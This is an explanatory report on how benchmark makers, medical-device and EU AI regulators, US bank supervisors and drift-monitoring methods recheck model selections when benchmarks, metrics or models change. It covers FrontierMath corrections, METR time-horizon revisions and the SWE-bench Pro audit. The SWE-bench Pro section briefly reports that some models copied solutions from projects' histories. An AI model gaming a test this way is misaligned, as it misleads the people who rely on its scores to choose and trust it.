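Drug regulators that accept a surrogate endpoint can require a later trial on the outcome. Benchmark makers, software regulators and banks also recheck earlier results, but software regulators and banks do so more often when a model changes than when a metric changes. The routines differ in what triggers a recheck, who measures what, and what users can rely on in the meantime. In Ma and Zhao's champion audit, for comparison, a new objective triggers a recheck, the engineer measures 120 of the surrogate's picks, and the old certificate gives users no assurance while they wait for the new floor.

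### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

When a benchmark's makers correct its answers, anyone who chose a model for its old score faces objective drift. The drift is mild because most of the models still exist and the makers can run them on the corrected problems.

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, with the hardest taking days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised corrected scores once people had checked the flags. For the next month, until the new version came out on 12 June, users had the old scores and a public warning. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42 percent of the original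 350.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed "broadly similar". The top-ranked model could still have changed. Epoch AI initially re-scored only a selection of notable models and had not yet added the GPT Pro line. The first comparison of old and new rankings therefore left out GPT-5.4 Pro, a former record holder that had scored 38 percent on the hardest tier of the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

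Epoch AI had made a smaller repair in January with very few runs. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes errors in two of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. One error was in the grading software, so Epoch AI graded the stored answers again. The other was in the wording, so models had to attempt the corrected problem, but Epoch AI ran only those that had scored above 10 percent. This was enough to keep the top places accurate, because a model below that mark had solved at most four problems. Two more would have brought it to only 12.5 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview already had 19 percent.

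Each problem is worth two percentage points, which can still decide a model's place within the leading group. GPT-5.2 solved the regraded problem at both its "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings, but the reworded one only at "high".

Epoch AI did this work itself, though OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of those 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI can't see. The difference isn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that access helped.

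### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 to get tighter estimates for the strongest models. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring.

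METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models that already had them. METR left out models that were no longer available, needed major changes to their supporting software, or were far behind the leading models at release. The table shows the 50 percent horizons in minutes for nine of the models.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |
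| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | no new estimate |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | no new estimate |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

The seven models with both old and new values keep their order, but the gaps between them changed. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. Mixing the columns would falsely suggest a change of order, because GPT-5's new value is higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's old one. That difference may come entirely from the new tasks.

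A forecaster had more to recalculate than someone who only wanted the best model. Estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, which shortened the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

The next revision, on 3 March, required no new runs at all. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length $t$:

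$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had penalised large values of $\beta$ by mistake, which made the curves too shallow and overstated the horizons of strong models. METR removed the penalty and refitted the curves to the same results. This lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12, but the model still ranked first on 20 March.

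The order is less likely to hold when the user needs a different level of reliability. The 80 percent horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Suppose one model has $h = 10$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$, and another has $h = 8$ hours and $\beta = 1$. The first has the longer 50 percent horizon, but its 80 percent horizon is about one hour, while the second model's is two. Each model's 50 and 80 percent horizons come from the same fitted curve, so a user can switch metrics without retesting.

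METR also found a case in which better results lower the score. When it replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those failures had made the fitted curve shallower. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled. A developer who chose by the 50 percent figure could therefore reject a model that does better on some tasks and no worse on the rest.

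### The withdrawn recommendation of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can make a requested change to real software without breaking what already works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the successor to an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after its own audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, which classed 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of tasks are broken overall. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details the task doesn't mention,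 while others accept incomplete solutions.

The audit covered only the tasks, and OpenAI published no ranking of models on the sound ones. The order at the top could well change without the broken tasks. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70 percent. The best score had reached 80.3 percent, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these passes may come from lax tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Removing the broken tasks could therefore affect some models' scores more than others'.

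OpenAI had a warning months earlier, when the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after the February recommendation. The discussion there includes an outside audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. Its author had raised the problem with the maintainers and received no reply. The old scores remain public. OpenAI advises developers to examine them carefully but names no replacement benchmark.

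### Planned and unplanned changes to regulated software

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing an authorised medical device. This would be slow for software that manufacturers retrain often, so a law of December 2022 allows them to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission.

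Under FDA guidance, a manufacturer's plan for updating its software should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol fixes the test data, performance measures and pass marks in advance. Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer release a retrained version of software that detects bleeding in brain scans, provided it still finds at least 92 percent of cases. If the retrained version finds only 91 percent, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps selling the earlier version.

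A new intended use falls outside the plan and needs a new submission. The same generally applies to a new performance measure, because the measures are part of what the FDA authorised. But this requirement covers only the manufacturer's measures. If hospitals start to care more about false alarms than missed cases, the device and the plan stay the same, and the plan requires no new test.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires any high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" to have a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has reached the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning in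 use if the provider specified those changes at the start.

For many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, and for others an outside body does. The existing assessment still covers the unmodified version.

A new purpose is therefore enough to require reassessment, even if the system would still meet every technical requirement, but a new metric often isn't. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. If the original assessment covered only hiring and the provider starts selling the software for deciding promotions, the purpose has changed. If an employer instead stops judging its recruits by their first-year reviews and starts judging them by how long they stay, the purpose is still hiring and nobody has modified the software. The definition therefore doesn't seem to apply, even though the best applicants on the new measure may be different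 people. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy metrics in their instructions, so a provider that changed those metrics would have to check whether it still complied.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

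### Revalidation at American banks

Banks use models to approve loans, set prices and detect money laundering. In 2011, American supervisors set out what they expected in a document called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

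Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected a bank to review every model at least once a year, validate material changes, and check any use beyond the model's original scope. Validators had to be independent of the model's builders. They examined the model's reasoning and data, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with outcomes. If they found serious faults, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until they were fixed. SR 11-7 also warned that a sound model becomes risky when a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. A lender that switched from minimising defaults to maximising profit would therefore have had a reason to revalidate, even with the same model and borrowers.

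The new guidance also covers validation, monitoring and models that banks buy from vendors. According to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), banks should tailor the work to their size, complexity and model risk. This probably gives each bank more say in when to revalidate. The FDIC addresses *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) to every institution it supervises but expects the guidance to matter most to those with over $30 billion in assets.

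The banking regulators' new model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that picks a chatbot by its benchmark score will therefore have to look elsewhere for rules on when to retest that choice.

### Alarms for a deployed model

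Scheduled reviews can catch an unannounced change too late. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes a test that updates with each new labelled case and raises an alarm only when the model's error has risen by more than a chosen margin.

Before deployment, the engineer uses labelled data to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the model's average error, and chooses a margin $m$. After each labelled case in deployment, the engineer calculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the current average error. An alarm goes off the first time $L_t > U + m$.

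An ordinary 95 percent confidence bound would not work here. It has a 5 percent risk of being wrong each time, so an engineer who checks it every day will eventually get a false alarm. The test needs a bound that holds at all times together. A simple one for errors between 0 and 1 is

$$L_t = \bar{e}_t - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(t(t+1)/\delta\big)}{2t}},$$

where $\bar{e}_t$ is the average error over the first $t$ cases. The chance that this bound is wrong at time $t$ is at most $\delta/(t(t+1))$, and these chances add up to $\delta$ over all times.

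If the limit $U + m$ is 15 percent and $\delta$ is 0.05, this bound takes about 820 labels to raise the alarm when the true error is 25 percent, and about 165 when it is 35 percent. Sharper bounds need fewer labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that its method also detects more harmful shifts sooner.

Shekhar and Ramdas's method also addresses the way a long good record hides a recent change. If the model's error is 10 percent on its first 2,000 cases and 25 percent afterwards, the simple test needs about 3,300 more labels instead of 820, because the old cases hold the average down. Their method calculates one set of bounds forwards from the start and another backwards from the present, and declares a change when the two no longer overlap.

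A drift alarm alone doesn't determine how to respond. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that uses several drift signals to estimate what kind of change has occurred and then picks a response. Some responses, such as recalibrating the model's outputs, need few resources, while others require new labels and retraining. The system also maintains a running certificate on the model's error. When the certificate can't rule out an unsafe error level, the system forces a fallback that users can rely on in the meantime.

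Experiments with parts of Drift2Act removed suggest that labels are most valuable when the error is uncertain and near the safety limit. With a fixed labelling rate, the system wasted labels in stable periods and tightened its certificate too slowly during drift. Without its estimate of the kind of drift, the system chose less suitable responses and took longer to recover.

Both methods monitor an average loss, so labels on the old objective can't reveal a change of objective either. The engineer needs labels on the new objective to calculate the current error and, in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the starting bound $U$. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work that supplements a small set of labels with model predictions. These methods use true labels to correct the predictions, so they can reduce the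 number of labels needed on the new objective, but not to zero.

### Which routines test the selected candidates

A monitor that covers all cases can miss a serious failure among the few that a model selects. Suppose a model scores 10,000 patients, and a clinic gives the 100 highest scorers a place in a programme. The error rate starts at 10 percent for all patients, then rises to 40 percent among those 100. The overall rate rises by only 0.3 points, so a test with a 15 percent limit would never trigger an alarm. The same test run only on the selected patients would trigger one after about 100 labels.

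| Routine | What people measure again | Selected candidates or an average |
|---|---|---|
| Champion audit | 120 of the surrogate's picks | selected |
| FrontierMath repair, January 2026 | leading models on one reworded problem | selected |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 14 of 33 models, mostly near the frontier at release | mostly selected |
| SWE-bench Pro audit | flagged tasks | neither, since OpenAI re-scored no models |
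| FDA change control plan | the modified device on test patients | usually an average over patients |
| EU reassessment | the modified system's compliance | depends on the provider's tests |
| Bank validation | predictions against outcomes | for loans, mostly the accepted ones |
| Sequential monitoring | every labelled case | an average, unless the engineer labels only picks |

An average over patients is the right measure for a device that examines each patient separately, but it is less suitable for one that ranks patients for a limited number of places. Banks end up testing only the applicants they approve, because nobody else has a loan to repay or default on. Like the champion audit, this shows how good the chosen applicants were but not whether the bank rejected better ones.

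An engineer could also run the sequential test on a surrogate's champions, counting how many fall below the certified floor. The permitted share is 20 percent. If the share rises to 40 percent, detecting the change with the simple bound takes about 165 true evaluations, while renewing the certificate takes 120. Renewing at once is therefore better when the engineer already knows that the objective has changed. Monitoring is useful for detecting changes that nobody reported, especially if normal work already produces true values.

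The 120-evaluation renewal doesn't suit a leaderboard, which has one fixed list of models and one winner. Ma and Zhao prove that certifying the best item on a fixed list takes true evaluations of every item, unless the items share structure that lets you infer one from another. Near-ties and noise require many more evaluations. On the diabetes task, certifying a setting as close enough to the best took 480,555 evaluations on average, compared with 340 for a recommendation without a certificate. Epoch AI could skip the weaker models in January only because one reworded problem could not have moved them to the top.

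Ma and Zhao cite a materials science project that used a model to screen millions of possible crystals for stability. An automated laboratory followed the model's rankings and reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent experts then re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known.
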